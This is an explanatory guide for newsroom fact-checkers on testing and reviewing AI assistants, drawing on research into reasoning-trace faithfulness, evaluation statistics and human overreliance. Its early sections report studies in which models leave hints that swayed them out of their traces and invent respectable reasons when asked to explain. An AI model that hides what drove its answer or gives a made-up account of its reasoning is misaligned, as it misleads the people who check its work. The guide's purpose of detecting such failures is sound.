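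Models acknowledged some kinds of hint more often than others. They acknowledged the hint 79.4% of the time when it was an answer supposedly taken from a stolen answer key, 53.9% when it was a Stanford professor's opinion, and 35.5% when it was a claim that the model had given the same answer in an earlier conversation. Fact-checkers can easily give the last two kinds of hint by accident. They give an authority's opinion when they write "Our health editor thinks this is false," and they include the model's previous answer when they ask a follow-up question in the same chat.

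In a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. This matters to anyone who uses a commercial assistant that hides the full trace, because the final answer they can read is less likely to mention the hint's influence.

These rates depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young's stricter method counted one only if the trace relied on the hint. When Young instead counted any mention of the hint, the overall rate rose from 69.7% to 82.6%, and the rate for the professor's opinion rose from 53.9% to 97.3%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly double its score in the earlier test by Chen and colleagues. Young suggests that plainer hints, a possible update to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement explain the gap. A faithfulness score for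 a product therefore means little unless the seller also describes the test.

### Asking the model to explain itself

A checker who distrusts a verdict may ask the model to explain it. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested how well this works. They chose 50 requests for which models' answers almost always included one particular item, such as Albert Einstein in a list of the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They then inserted into the model's reasoning trace a reason to leave that item out, as if the model had written it. Some reasons were absurd, such as hatred of humans, and others were plausible, such as pseudoscientific groups' use of Einstein's name.

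DeepSeek-R1 included the expected item 99.7% of the time originally, but only 26.4% of the time after Hao and colleagues inserted an absurd reason for omitting it. The words in a trace can therefore influence the answer. But when asked why the item was missing, the models often did not give the inserted reason. The three models disclosed absurd reasons in 1.0% to 17.9% of replies and plausible ones in 14.2% to 70.9%. Otherwise they tended to make up a respectable reason, such as wanting a range of scientific fields.

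The experiment was artificial, because nobody normally edits an assistant's trace in secret. Even so, a model's reply to "Why did you say that?" is newly generated text, and checkers should not treat it as a record of the earlier decision. They should save the original trace, if the product shows one, and use follow-up questions to get evidence they can verify.

Even the original trace may continue after the model has decided. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) examined nine open-weight models and found that they had often settled on an answer internally before the trace reached it, so some of the later steps were commentary on a choice already made.

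### Unfaithful or only incomplete

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests confuse an incomplete trace with an unfaithful one. A trace is a short summary of a huge calculation, so it has to leave things out. Their own hint test classed at least 80% of cases as unfaithful, but other measures gave different results. In one, they replaced the whole trace with three dots. If the answer changed, the trace must have contributed to it. For one small model and one kind of hint, the answer changed in 60% of the cases that the hint test had classed as unfaithful.

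They also sampled the same question many times. The chance that at least one of 16 traces would mention the professor's opinion was nearly 90% for one small Google model but below 50% for two others. Sampling more traces hardly helped when the hint was in the formatting or in hidden data. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate the problem but still regard any notable degree of unfaithfulness as dangerous.

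Whether a trace is unfaithful or merely incomplete matters for research on how models work, but it matters less to fact-checkers, because someone who reads one trace misses the professor's influence either way. None of these experiments used fact-checks, and most used multiple-choice questions, so we cannot infer from them how often a current assistant's trace leaves out something that swayed its verdict.

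### Judging the argument on its merits

Fact-checkers can still use a trace that may be unfaithful, because the evidence for a claim lies outside the model. If a trace includes the point that two waiting lists overlap, a checker can confirm this with Public Health Scotland. The point is correct even if it did not influence the model's verdict. Barez and colleagues give a similar example from medicine. A model might reach a diagnosis by copying similar cases and then justify it from a textbook, but the justification could still help a doctor verify the diagnosis.

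This is a good reply, and it suits fact-checking better than most uses of AI because a published check has to be supported by its evidence anyway. But it covers only the steps that someone actually checks, and it can't reveal a bias in what the model mentions. Suppose a model adds helpful context to one party's misleading statistics and omits it for the other's. Every sentence in every trace could be true, and an editor who reviewed the traces one at a time might never notice the bias.

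Faithfulness also matters for predicting how the model will handle other claims. A model that reached its verdict through a sound argument may handle similar claims well, but one that recalled the verdict from memory may fail on a new claim. Barez and colleagues used a model to classify 1,000 recent papers involving reasoning traces and found that 21.7% relied on a model's trace as an account of how it worked. One system they discuss detects rumours in short videos and counts as "explainable" because it writes out reasons for its decisions.

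### Five tests a fact-checking desk can run

A desk can look for hidden influences by changing one thing at a time and running the check again. These tests need no special software, but someone has to write the altered versions carefully.

| Test | What to change | What should happen | What another result suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question | Nothing, but start a new chat | The verdict stays the same | The verdict depends partly on chance |
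| Reverse the claim | "More than 10%" becomes "10% or less" | The verdict reverses | The model favours one label or goes along with the wording |
| Remove the key document | Take out the source that decides the case | The model reports too little evidence | The verdict came from other documents, training or a guess |
| Change the speaker's party | Keep the same words and evidence | The verdict stays the same | The speaker's identity swayed the model |
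| Add an irrelevant authority | "A famous physicist believes this" | The verdict stays the same | The model treated an opinion as evidence |

The desk should first repeat the same check to see how much the verdict varies when nothing has changed. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026) ran each check three times and counted a verdict as consistent only if all three runs matched. This is a fairly weak test, because a model that returns "false" 80% of the time and "true" the other 20% will still give the same verdict in all three runs 52% of the time. With ten runs, that falls to about 11%. The desk can also shuffle the evidence between runs, as *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) did, to see whether the order of the documents affects the verdict.

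Some assistants will easily pass a consistency check. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) found that its chatbots gave highly consistent verdicts on the same headline in different conversations. But those chatbots had to use a fact-checking site where possible, which probably made consistency easier, and consistent verdicts can still be wrong.

Reversing a claim is a more demanding test than rewording it. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) compared models' answers to opposite versions of the same question. When the evidence was provided, the answers were exactly consistent for about three-quarters of the pairs (215 of 288 for a Qwen model and 210 of 288 for a Llama model). Opposite versions caused more inconsistency than ordinary rewording for every model tested. The reversed claim must be a true opposite. "Unemployment rose" and "unemployment fell" are not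 true opposites, because both are false if the rate stayed the same.

For the document test, the desk should turn off web search and supply the evidence by hand, or the model may find the removed page again. An unchanged verdict is suspicious but not conclusive, since models can often reach the same answer by more than one route. Altering a fact instead of removing it is a stricter test. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) uses this approach to distinguish a verdict that depends on its stated argument from one that merely agrees with it. In the Scottish example, the desk could change the official estimate from 578,804 people to 924,000, or about one in six. If the trace repeats the new figure but the verdict stays at "unreliable", the figure probably didn't decide the verdict. The desk should label the altered page clearly and delete it afterwards so that nobody mistakes it for evidence.

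The desk could also replace the document with an older one. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* tells its models not to reject a claim about one year just because a figure from a different year disagrees. A model that followed this rule would leave the claim unresolved, whereas in the Miller case GPT mixed up the dates when it searched for "current" ownership.

Changing the speaker to whom a statement is attributed can greatly change a model's agreement with it. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Germani and Spitale in which agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85% with no named source to zero when the prompt attributed it to "a person from China". The explanation in the model's output was that a Chinese person would be expected to agree with the Chinese government, but that expectation has no bearing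 on the statement itself.

This test works only if the claim means the same thing whoever makes it. It works for "One in six Scots are on a waiting list" but not for "my party cut waiting lists". *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) suggests checking a reworded claim by asking whether any possible evidence would support one version but not the other. If so, the versions are different claims and may deserve different verdicts.

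The desk should record refusals as well as verdicts. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) asked a small Llama model to write passages for and against various claims, as a step in a fact-checking system. When asked for a passage supporting a claim about the Trump administration and the singer Billie Eilish, the model replied that it was unable to verify the claim. If a model refuses one side more often than the other, the evidence becomes lopsided before anyone considers a verdict.

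The trace from the authority test is worth reading even if the verdict stays the same. A good trace might include the point that the physicist has no expertise in health statistics. If the verdict changes and the physicist doesn't appear in the trace, the desk has found an unfaithful or incomplete trace in its own work. The simplest precaution is to keep colleagues' opinions out of the prompt.

Each altered version needs several runs, because a single changed verdict could be due to chance. A verdict can pass the tests and still be wrong. A program that always answered "false" would pass the tests for repetition, party and authority, and would fail only when the desk reversed the claim or removed the document.

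### Editing the trace instead of replying

A checker who finds a faulty step in a model's reasoning usually points it out in the chat. *CO-FACTCHECKER* (Sahnan, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that lets an expert correct the reasoning trace itself. The system, Co-FactChecker, first searches for evidence and produces a trace, a verdict and a short explanation. The expert comments in ordinary language, and a second model turns each comment into an edit that removes a step, rewrites it or adds guidance at the end of the trace. The first model then continues from the edited trace and writes a new verdict.

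In the Miller case, an expert might remove the step that treats a brewery in Milwaukee as proof of American ownership and add an instruction to find the parent companies as of September 2014. In an ordinary chat, the mistaken step would stay in the conversation and could keep influencing the model.

Sahnan and colleagues express this advantage mathematically. Let *L* be the lowest expected error the model can reach once the faulty step is gone. In a chat, where the step remains, they show that:

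expected error ≥ *L* + β, with β greater than zero

Better feedback can't remove β, because a chat can only add text. But the proof assumes that a faulty step left in the chat always does some harm. Whether it does, and how much, varies by model, so the practical case for editing depends on the experiments.

The study tested the system on two datasets. ExClaim contains 987 claims from four fact-checking sites, and AmbiguousSnopes contains 172 claims from Snopes that were neither fully true nor fully false. The system had to choose from the labels used by each site and could go through up to three rounds of feedback.

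| Method | Label F1, ExClaim | Label F1, AmbiguousSnopes |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Expert feedback in a chat | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Expert feedback as trace edits | 0.28 | 0.32 |

Feedback clearly helped on ExClaim, where the 95% confidence interval for the gain over the model alone was 0.07 to 0.16. On AmbiguousSnopes, the interval only just excluded zero. Feedback's lead over an ordinary chat was within the margin of error on both collections (−0.04 to 0.12 and −0.001 to 0.14), and it tended to shrink with larger models. On AmbiguousSnopes, the lead was 0.08, 0.04 and 0.02 with the 14-, 32- and 70-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-R1, respectively.

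The "expert" in these tests was another model, GPT-4o mini, which could see the published fact-check and was told, among other things, to check whether the label matched the published one. A real fact-checker working on a new claim has no published fact-check to consult, so the gains probably overstate what a person could achieve. Even with this help, F1 reached only 0.28 and 0.32. The labels were detailed and often close in meaning, but a fact-checking desk still could not publish verdicts this inaccurate.

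In a small trial, two professional fact-checkers and three researchers tried both approaches and generally preferred editing, partly because it left them with one coherent argument instead of several fragments. They rated the usefulness of working with a model at 3.3 out of 5, where 3 meant "It has potential". One participant took a while to realise that the trace was changing in place. Another found that the system had misunderstood a comment and made the wrong edit, and that the reasoning was then hard to correct.

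Participants also complained that the model treated thin evidence as sufficient and guessed at the missing details. Editing can't fix this when the necessary document is absent, and Co-FactChecker did not search again after receiving feedback. The model also confused direct quotations with journalists' paraphrases, a mistake a professional would notice at once.

Hao and colleagues found that inserting text into a model's reasoning trace can change its answer dramatically, even when the inserted reason is absurd. An expert's mistaken edit could therefore lead the model to a wrong verdict that looks well argued. A desk that edits traces should keep the original version and record who changed what, so that a second editor can tell which parts of the argument came from the model and which from a colleague.

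## Testing an assistant before and after it is put to use

Published scores come from other people's claims, languages and search settings, so a fact-checking desk needs its own test before it relies on an assistant. Many reporters only try a tool for a while and form an impression, which Cynthia Tu, a data reporter at *Sahan Journal*, calls "vibe checks". In CJR's *I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism* (2025), Jeremy Merrill of *The Washington Post* explains why spot checks weren't enough: "Is it 60 percent accurate? Seventy? Ninety-five? You just don't know."

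### Deciding which errors matter

The test should cover one task, described narrowly enough for two people to agree on whether the assistant has done it. "Help with fact-checks" is too vague, but "find the official figure that was current when the politician spoke" is specific enough. *Methods for Evaluating AI Tools in Journalism* (Dungee, 2026), written for the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), reviews the research on testing. In a note to the review, the centre's director, Amy Mitchell, writes that no single set of criteria fits every use, and advises newsrooms to work out first what problem they want to solve, how staff will use the output and how often the underlying data change.

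The desk then lists the possible errors and decides which are serious. If a tool proposes verdicts, calling a politician's accurate statement false is serious, because publishing that verdict would be an unfair accusation. A clumsy explanation is only a nuisance. *Towards Real-World Validity in Generative AI Benchmarks* (Li, Hagar and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop where 23 journalism professionals imagined how a system could violate a value such as accuracy, transparency or timeliness, then designed a test case for it. In the same way, a desk could test timeliness with a claim about unemployment made the day before new figures came out, and fail any assistant that judged the claim by the new figures.

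Some tools need to be tested on the statements they don't flag. Online News Association's *Case Study* describes an experimental tool that the German magazine *Der Spiegel* built to check its own articles. The tool extracts factual statements, checks them against the model's knowledge and the web, and gives each a confidence score. Fact-checkers then investigate the statements with low scores. The most dangerous error is a high score for a wrong statement, because nobody is alerted to it and a test that examined only the alerts would miss it. The case study gives no measured results, so it is unclear how often this happens.

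### Collecting and labelling the claims

The test claims should come from the desk's recent work and roughly match its usual mix of languages and subjects. If the desk mostly publishes checks of claims that turn out to be wrong, published checks alone are a poor sample, and the test set should also include claims that reporters looked into and dropped because they were accurate.

An assistant can take its answer from a published fact-check, so the desk should put each claim to it before publishing its own article, as Full Fact (2026) did in its trial of chatbots. Someone also has to search for checks by other organisations and read the assistant's links in case the search missed any. The desk should put claims with an existing check in a separate group and use them to test how well the assistant finds earlier work. It should also leave out any claim it used while adjusting the prompt, as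 Caulfield kept the practice items separate from the 82 photographs.

Two people then label every claim without seeing each other's verdict or the assistant's. A third person settles disagreements, and the desk records how many there were. Even the professionals whom Arya and colleagues hired disagreed about 27% of new claims. Agreement can be just as hard to reach on simpler tasks. ClaimCheck's developers, who were building a fact-checking prototype, had to sort matches between statements into categories. They cut the categories from three to two and were still in doubt during the fourth round of trial labelling (LSE, 2022). A desk can find such disagreements with little effort by labelling 20 claims first, and can then rewrite the instructions wherever the labels differ.

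Labelling is the most time-consuming part of the test. If a check takes an hour, a second set of labels for 200 claims takes 200 hours, or five working weeks. A small desk may prefer to start with a quicker task, such as matching, where a person can label an item in seconds. It could also share the work with another organisation that covers the same subjects.

The desk should write down the pass mark for overall accuracy and for each serious error before anyone looks at the results. People who have already seen a score of 90% can easily persuade themselves that 90% was what they wanted. Choosing the best of many attempts causes a similar problem. CJR's *Journalists Need Their Own Benchmark Tests for AI Tools* (2025) describes research that found large AI companies privately tested many variants of their models and released only the best scores. A desk that tries ten prompts on the same claims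 and reports the highest score makes the same mistake. It should run the winning prompt on new claims.

### What 90% accuracy can hide

Suppose the desk collects 200 claims, 160 false and 40 true, and the assistant gives the answers below. The numbers are invented.

| Desk's label | Assistant answers "true" | Assistant answers "false" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| False | 8 | 152 | 160 |
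| Total | 36 | 164 | 200 |

The assistant gets 180 of the 200 claims right, or 90%. A program that always answered "false" would get 80%. The assistant calls 12 of the 40 true claims false, so 30% of accurate statements would lead to an unfair accusation if nobody caught the mistake. It also calls eight false claims true, which make up 22% of its 36 "true" verdicts.

Only 7% of its "false" verdicts are wrong (12 of 164), but an editor who checked those less carefully for that reason would be making a mistake if the mix of claims changed. Suppose the desk covers a debate in which half of 200 statements are true, and the assistant makes errors at the same rates as before. It would call 30 true statements false and five false statements true. As a result, 24% of its "false" verdicts would be wrong, up from 7%, while the share of its "true" verdicts that were wrong would fall to 7%. Overall accuracy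 would drop to 82.5%, although the assistant had not changed.

The 90% is also uncertain, because another 200 claims would give a slightly different score. The usual formula for a 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.042

The assistant's accuracy on similar claims is therefore probably between 86% and 94%. To be confident that the accuracy is at least 90%, the desk needs the assistant to get about 190 of the 200 claims right. Results for smaller groups of claims are much less certain. For example, the assistant gave only 36 "true" verdicts, so the same formula gives a margin of about 14 points for the 22% of them that were wrong. Halving a margin takes four times as many claims. The margin also accounts only for chance in which claims were included, not for errors from bad labels or leaked answers.

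The desk should also run each claim several times to find unstable verdicts. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports on an exam that measures how often models get easy questions right every time. The best model scored 92.4%. Five runs of 200 claims would produce 1,000 answers about only 200 claims, so the desk cannot use 1,000 in the formula.

A score means little until the desk compares it with how well people do the job now. The fairest comparison tests both on the same claims, much as Li and Bakker compared AI-written and human notes on the same posts. Suppose a fact-checker working at normal speed gets 184 of the 200 claims right and the assistant gets 180. Only the fact-checker is right on 14 claims, and only the assistant is right on ten. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur more than half the time,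 so the test does not show that either is better. The fact-checker cannot also be one of the two labellers, because the test would then partly compare that person's verdicts with their own labels.

### A clean run of 150 checks

Rare errors are harder to measure than common ones. Suppose the desk runs 150 checks and finds no serious error. If the true rate were 2%, the chance of such a clean run would be:

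0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05

If an assistant makes no serious errors in a run of checks, dividing three by the number of checks gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably possible. After a clean run of 150, the true rate could still be as high as about 2%. At ten checks a week, that would mean about ten serious errors a year for reviewers to catch. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the desk would need about 3,000 checks without a serious error, which would take nearly six years at the same pace.

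A small desk cannot show by sampling alone that serious errors are extremely rare, but it can look for them deliberately with what CJR calls "fail tests". These might include a fake magazine cover, two politicians with the same surname, or a statistic that counts cases instead of people. The desk should report these results separately, because deliberately tricky cases do not represent ordinary work. The tests can reveal real weaknesses, but they cannot rule out errors that nobody thought to test for.

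### What newsrooms have measured

CNTI's review, published in October 2026, found many studies of how journalists use AI tools but little research on methods for evaluating them. The existing research leaves out the business side of journalism. Dungee therefore begins with other fields, where engineers also find evaluation difficult. Most methods there start with a tool's output, because examining its inner workings is practically impossible. Mitchell notes that news providers used to aim for 100% accuracy when AI mainly produced content, but now use it to help staff in far more complex ways. Mitchell calls for research on how successful teams measure their tools and how well human review works, and regards retesting after model updates as an open question.

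A small test can show a newsroom which tasks a chatbot does well. In tests published by CJR, journalism professor Hilke Schellmann and colleagues asked four chatbots to summarise local government meetings in three places. They ran six prompts five times each and compared the results with summaries written by people. Three of the four chatbots wrote better short summaries than people did, with more facts and almost no hallucinations. The chatbots' long summaries contained only about half the facts in the human ones, which had taken three to four hours each to write. A newsroom that tested only short summaries might have wrongly trusted the tools with long ones.

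The team also asked five research tools for papers related to four published studies, and compared the answers with the studies' own reference lists. Most tools found less than 6% of the listed papers. This comparison is harsh, because a reference list may omit useful papers. But the tools' results also differed from one another, and most tools gave different results when the team repeated the test a few days later. The results were published in August 2025, so the test's design is now more useful than the scores.

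Some newsrooms have only estimates of how long human checking takes. Journalists at *Bergens Tidende*, a Norwegian daily, use AI to write short versions of finished stories. Its development editor told Trattner that a reporter needs between a few seconds and a couple of minutes to check one, and an editor another minute or two. Writing the short version by hand takes three to five minutes. On these figures the tool usually saves time, but the two checks can take four minutes, which could erase the saving. The editor also guessed that one version in ten needs a fix. Trattner asked three news organisations how much work human checking takes, and none had measured it. Two of them help to fund Trattner's research centre.

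More than 25 members of the Arab Fact-Checking Network used Full Fact's tools in a 2024 pilot, and 15 completed surveys before and after. According to Full Fact's *Strengthening Arab fact checking*, 13 of the 15 said the tools significantly sped up their work. This is encouraging, but the organisations that answered may have been the most enthusiastic ones, and impressions of speed are weaker evidence than recorded times. Full Fact also supplied the tools it was evaluating. The members wanted to continue but lost access in 2025, after Google cut its funding, and many said this harmed their work.

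Politico, the American political news company, also stopped using some AI tools that, according to Aspen Digital, were the subject of a labour arbitration. MediaPost's *AI Fail: Politico Tool Generates Factual Errors* describes earlier criticism of two Politico tools for their errors. LETO produced summaries so quickly that editors could barely keep up, and it put factual and spelling errors on the home page. Report Builder generated false statements. Politico's deputy editor in chief, Joe Schatz, argued that Report Builder did not have to meet the usual editorial standard because it sat "outside the newsroom". A desk should decide before a trial whether that standard applies to a tool, since readers may not know which department produced a false statement.

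Safeguards do not catch every error either. Arana (2026), in *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts*, describes an experiment with 150-word news summaries in which one got past the guardrails. None of these newsroom trials measured how often an assistant's verdicts on new claims were right, so they cannot replace a desk's own test.

### Running the assistant alongside normal work

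An assistant that passes the first test should next run alongside normal work for several weeks. It handles the same claims as the fact-checkers, who see its answer only after they have decided their own verdict. An editor then examines every difference. The desk publishes nothing that depends on the assistant during this period, so the only harm from a mistake is the time spent examining it. The parallel run also supplies new claims for later tests.

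Testing an assistant before fact-checkers use it cannot show how they will behave once they see its answers. *Domain-Specific Evaluation Strategies for AI in Journalism* (2024) therefore treats the interaction between people and AI as something to evaluate in its own right. A simple way to do this is to assign new claims at random, half to fact-checkers who can use the assistant and half to fact-checkers who cannot. The desk then compares the two groups' errors and the time they took, including time spent checking the assistant's output. If fact-checkers choose when to use the assistant, they may pick the easy claims and make it look faster than it is.

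Live use also reveals timing problems. In Li and Bakker's trial, the AI notes arrived late, a problem that a test on stored posts would have missed.

### Audits and logs

After launch, someone should regularly recheck a random sample of the assistant's work. The sample must include output that people accepted without complaint, because unnoticed errors are found there. Checking only suspicious answers may turn up more mistakes, but it cannot show how common mistakes are overall. If the tool ranks or filters claims, the sample must also include some of the claims the tool rejected.

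Suppose a desk audits 30 outputs a month. If 5% of all outputs are wrong, the audit has a 79% chance of finding at least one error. If only 1% are wrong, the chance is 26%, but it rises to 84% over six months, when the desk has audited 180 outputs. Small audits therefore become useful when the desk combines them, but it can do this only if the assistant stayed the same throughout. The desk has to record which version produced each output.

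A log makes this possible, and also lets an editor reconstruct how a mistake happened. For every check that uses the assistant, it should contain:

- the claim, the date and time, and the name of the person using the assistant;
- the full prompt, including any standing instructions;
- the exact model version and settings, and whether web search was on;
- the search queries and saved copies of the pages the model used;
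- the complete answer, with the reasoning trace if the product shows one;
- what the person accepted, changed or rejected, how long this took, and any later correction.

Software can record most of this automatically. If staff must copy it by hand, they will probably skip it on busy days, when mistakes are more likely. The log may also contain confidential material, such as a source's name or an unpublished document. *Der Spiegel*'s developers raised data protection as a concern for this reason, and Schellmann's team examined what personal or confidential data each company collected. The desk should restrict access to the log and decide in advance how long to keep it.

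### When the supplier changes the model

A new model can be better overall but worse at a fact-checking desk's particular task. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it emphasised the model's improved visual reasoning. CJR reports that the Tow Center found a slight improvement when it tested the model on identifying when and where a photograph was taken, and by whom. But Bellingcat, an investigative group, found GPT-5 significantly worse than the older o4-mini-high at geolocation (working out where a picture was taken). The two tasks sound almost identical, so a desk that relied on one result could have badly misjudged the model's performance on the other.

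The desk should use a fixed, dated version of the model where the supplier offers one, and retest before moving to another. The retest can use a fixed set of old claims, with saved evidence and web search turned off, to show whether the new model repeats past failures or makes new ones. It should also include a set of recent claims, because the old ones may have entered the new model's training text. The desk should compare individual answers as well as totals, because two models with the same accuracy can fail on different claims.

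An assistant's answers can also change without announcement, for instance because its search tool finds different pages. Full Fact now asks leading models the same questions every day. *A benchmark for AI to build trust* lists consistency as one of the five qualities Full Fact scores, along with factuality, transparency, timeliness and civic responsibility. The first report in the series was *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. A small desk could ask its assistant the same ten questions every Monday and compare the answers with last week's. Any unexpected change would be a reason to run the full retest early.

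### Switching the assistant off

Partnership on AI's *AI Adoption for Newsrooms*, a ten-step guide, starts with the purpose of a tool and ends with when to retire it. A desk should write down its conditions for pausing or retiring an assistant before launch, while nobody yet depends on it. It should pause the affected task at once if a serious error reaches publication, if the supplier changes the model and the desk has not retested it, or if the log stops working. It should also stop using the assistant for a task if checking the output regularly takes longer than doing the work by hand.

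The threshold for pausing the assistant over ordinary errors should allow for chance. If the desk has accepted an error rate of 5%, it should expect one or two mistakes in a monthly audit of 30 outputs. Five or more would occur less than 2% of the time if the rate were still 5%, so that result would justify a pause and a larger audit. One named person should have the authority to stop the assistant without waiting for a meeting. The pause can be limited to one language or task if the errors are confined to it. The desk should also use the log to find and recheck earlier work with the same fault.

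Fact-checkers also need to keep practising the manual method. The Arab organisations lost their tools because of a funding decision elsewhere, and any desk could lose access through a price rise, an outage or a closed account. Doing some checks each week without the assistant maintains those skills and gives the desk recent manual results to compare with the assistant's in the next test.

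## Arranging human review so that errors are caught

Testing an assistant shows how often it is wrong, but whether its mistakes reach readers depends on the person who reviews its work. The reviewer can err through *overreliance*, which means accepting a wrong answer from the model, or *underreliance*, which means rejecting a right one. A reviewer could avoid overreliance entirely by rejecting every answer, or underreliance by approving every answer, so human review guarantees little until the desk knows how often the reviewer makes each mistake.

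### How often people accept a wrong verdict

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that closely resembles the review of a proposed verdict. They recruited 208 non-experts through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and gave each eight claims from fact-checking sites. A model had labelled every claim true or false, and half of its labels were wrong. The screen showed the label, a certainty score and buttons that opened two evidence documents. Participants had five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the model's label or do more research.

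They accepted the label 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. If reviewers at a desk behaved the same way but only 10% of the labels were wrong, then out of 100 labels they would accept 66 right ones and about four wrong ones. About 5% of the labels they approved would be wrong, and they would send 24 right labels back for more research. The real error rate could be higher, because people who rarely see an error may stop looking for one.

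A third of the participants also saw a written explanation of the verdict, and another third saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty. The rest saw only the label and score restated in a sentence. The three groups accepted 39%, 32% and 36% of the wrong labels, and the type of explanation made no statistically significant difference to acceptance. But Warren and colleagues designed the study to detect medium-sized effects, so it could have missed a small one.

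The explanations did lead people to read less of the evidence. Without a written explanation, 83% of participants opened all of it, compared with 55% of those who saw the uncertainty explanation and 57% of those who saw the verdict explanation. Participants who trusted the system more also tended to use the evidence less. Warren and colleagues hid the sources' names, and some participants tried to guess how reliable a document was from its style or its use of statistics. A desk can prevent this guesswork by showing the source and date beside each passage.

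### An experiment in which explanations hid errors

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, found that explanations did make people miss errors. They asked 162 people in the United States to check details that a model had extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. The researchers replaced some details with plausible false ones, so about 30% were wrong. One group could read the full article as a PDF, another saw the three passages that a search program had ranked most relevant, and the third saw only a model's explanation.

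| What the reviewer saw | Time per answer | All answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 71.5% | about 26% | about 9% |
| Three passages | 33.0 seconds | 64.7% | about 19% | about 16% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 seconds | 86.5% | about 60% | about 2% |

The last two columns are calculated from the study's average accuracy and acceptance rates, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. They show a problem that is hard to see from overall accuracy. The three groups judged 85.7%, 83.1% and 80.8% of the answers correctly, and the differences were not statistically significant. Overall accuracy hides the problem because people who read explanations approved nearly everything, which was the right decision for the 70% of answers that were correct. They were also just as confident as the other groups.

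The three groups were about equally accurate on simple details, such as a location, but on lists and summaries, people with the full article did significantly better than those with an explanation. The hardest claims for fact-checkers are more like the summaries, because the decisive information is often spread across several documents.

### Why the two results differ

The most likely reason is access to the evidence. In Warren and colleagues' study, everyone could open the documents beside the explanation, and all but three people did so at least once. In the other study, the people who read explanations could not see the article, so they had nothing to compare the explanation with.

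The explanations also differed. Those in Warren and colleagues' study quoted the evidence, and one participant reported that "by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic". Irons and colleagues prompted the model to justify every answer, including the false ones, although some of its responses still contained objections. Participants had been told that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, so they mistook a one-sided argument for an independent check.

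Warren and colleagues also made it easy for participants to be cautious, because they could choose "do more research" without having to do any. Irons and colleagues asked participants to decide between correct and incorrect. The certainty scores may also have helped, since participants accepted 63% of the high-certainty labels and 47% of the low-certainty ones. Neither study varied these features one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

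In Warren and colleagues' first trial sessions, which had no time limit, people often read the evidence and ignored the model. The researchers added the five-minute limit and changed the question partly to make participants pay attention to the model. Only a few people took part in these sessions, but a desk that wants reviewers to read the evidence has to give them time to do it.

### Earlier experiments with weaker models

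The concern about persuasive explanations dates back to GPT-3.5. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 crowdworkers (people paid for small online tasks) judged the truth of claims that other people had written to deceive. Without help, they were right 59% of the time. Accuracy rose to 73% with ten Wikipedia passages and 74% with a ChatGPT explanation. Workers took 2.5 minutes per claim with the passages and 1.0 minute with the explanation.

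But when the explanation was wrong, accuracy fell to 35%. People with no help got 49% of the same claims right, and people with passages got 54%. Participants who relied on a wrong explanation often said that it had looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages. Those who rejected it had most often noticed that it contradicted itself. For example, one explanation called a claim about where a man had died and been buried false but gave details that supported the claim.

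In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed 40 political headlines to 2,159 Americans, some of whom also saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5. The model correctly labelled 90% of the false headlines but only 15% of the true ones, and it called another 20% of the true ones false. Its fact-checks did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, and belief in the true headlines it had mislabelled fell by about 13 percentage points. Fact-checks written by people did help, but those fact-checks were accurate.

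Better models make fewer errors, which has changed the average result. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) gave 705 Americans chatbots that ran on GPT-5.1, searched the web and consulted fact-checking sites where possible. The chatbots labelled 80% to 91% of headlines correctly, depending on the chatbot and the type of headline, and generally moved people's trust in the right direction. But their greater accuracy had not made people noticeably better at resisting the errors that remained. In the first of two experiments, trust in a true headline rose by 0.93 points on a five-point scale after a correct verdict and fell by 0.96 after an incorrect one.

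### From crowdworkers to professionals

Professional fact-checkers may do better than these participants because they know their sources, can call an expert, and have reputations that depend on the result. But they also review drafts under deadline, sometimes many in a row, and a long run of good drafts could make them less careful. Experiments that measure how often working fact-checkers approve a model's wrong verdict are hard to find, so their rate of overreliance is unknown.

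Most of the evidence about journalists describes how they work but doesn't measure the errors they miss. *Epstein Files Engine* (2026) reports on a document search tool at *The New York Times*. Between February and mid-June 2026, more than 100 journalists asked it 4,500 questions, and at least 20 of its written reports contributed to published articles. The newsroom told its journalists to distrust statistical claims, treat the tool's reports as fallible and verify findings against the cited documents. The instructions are sensible, but the figures show only how much journalists used the tool.

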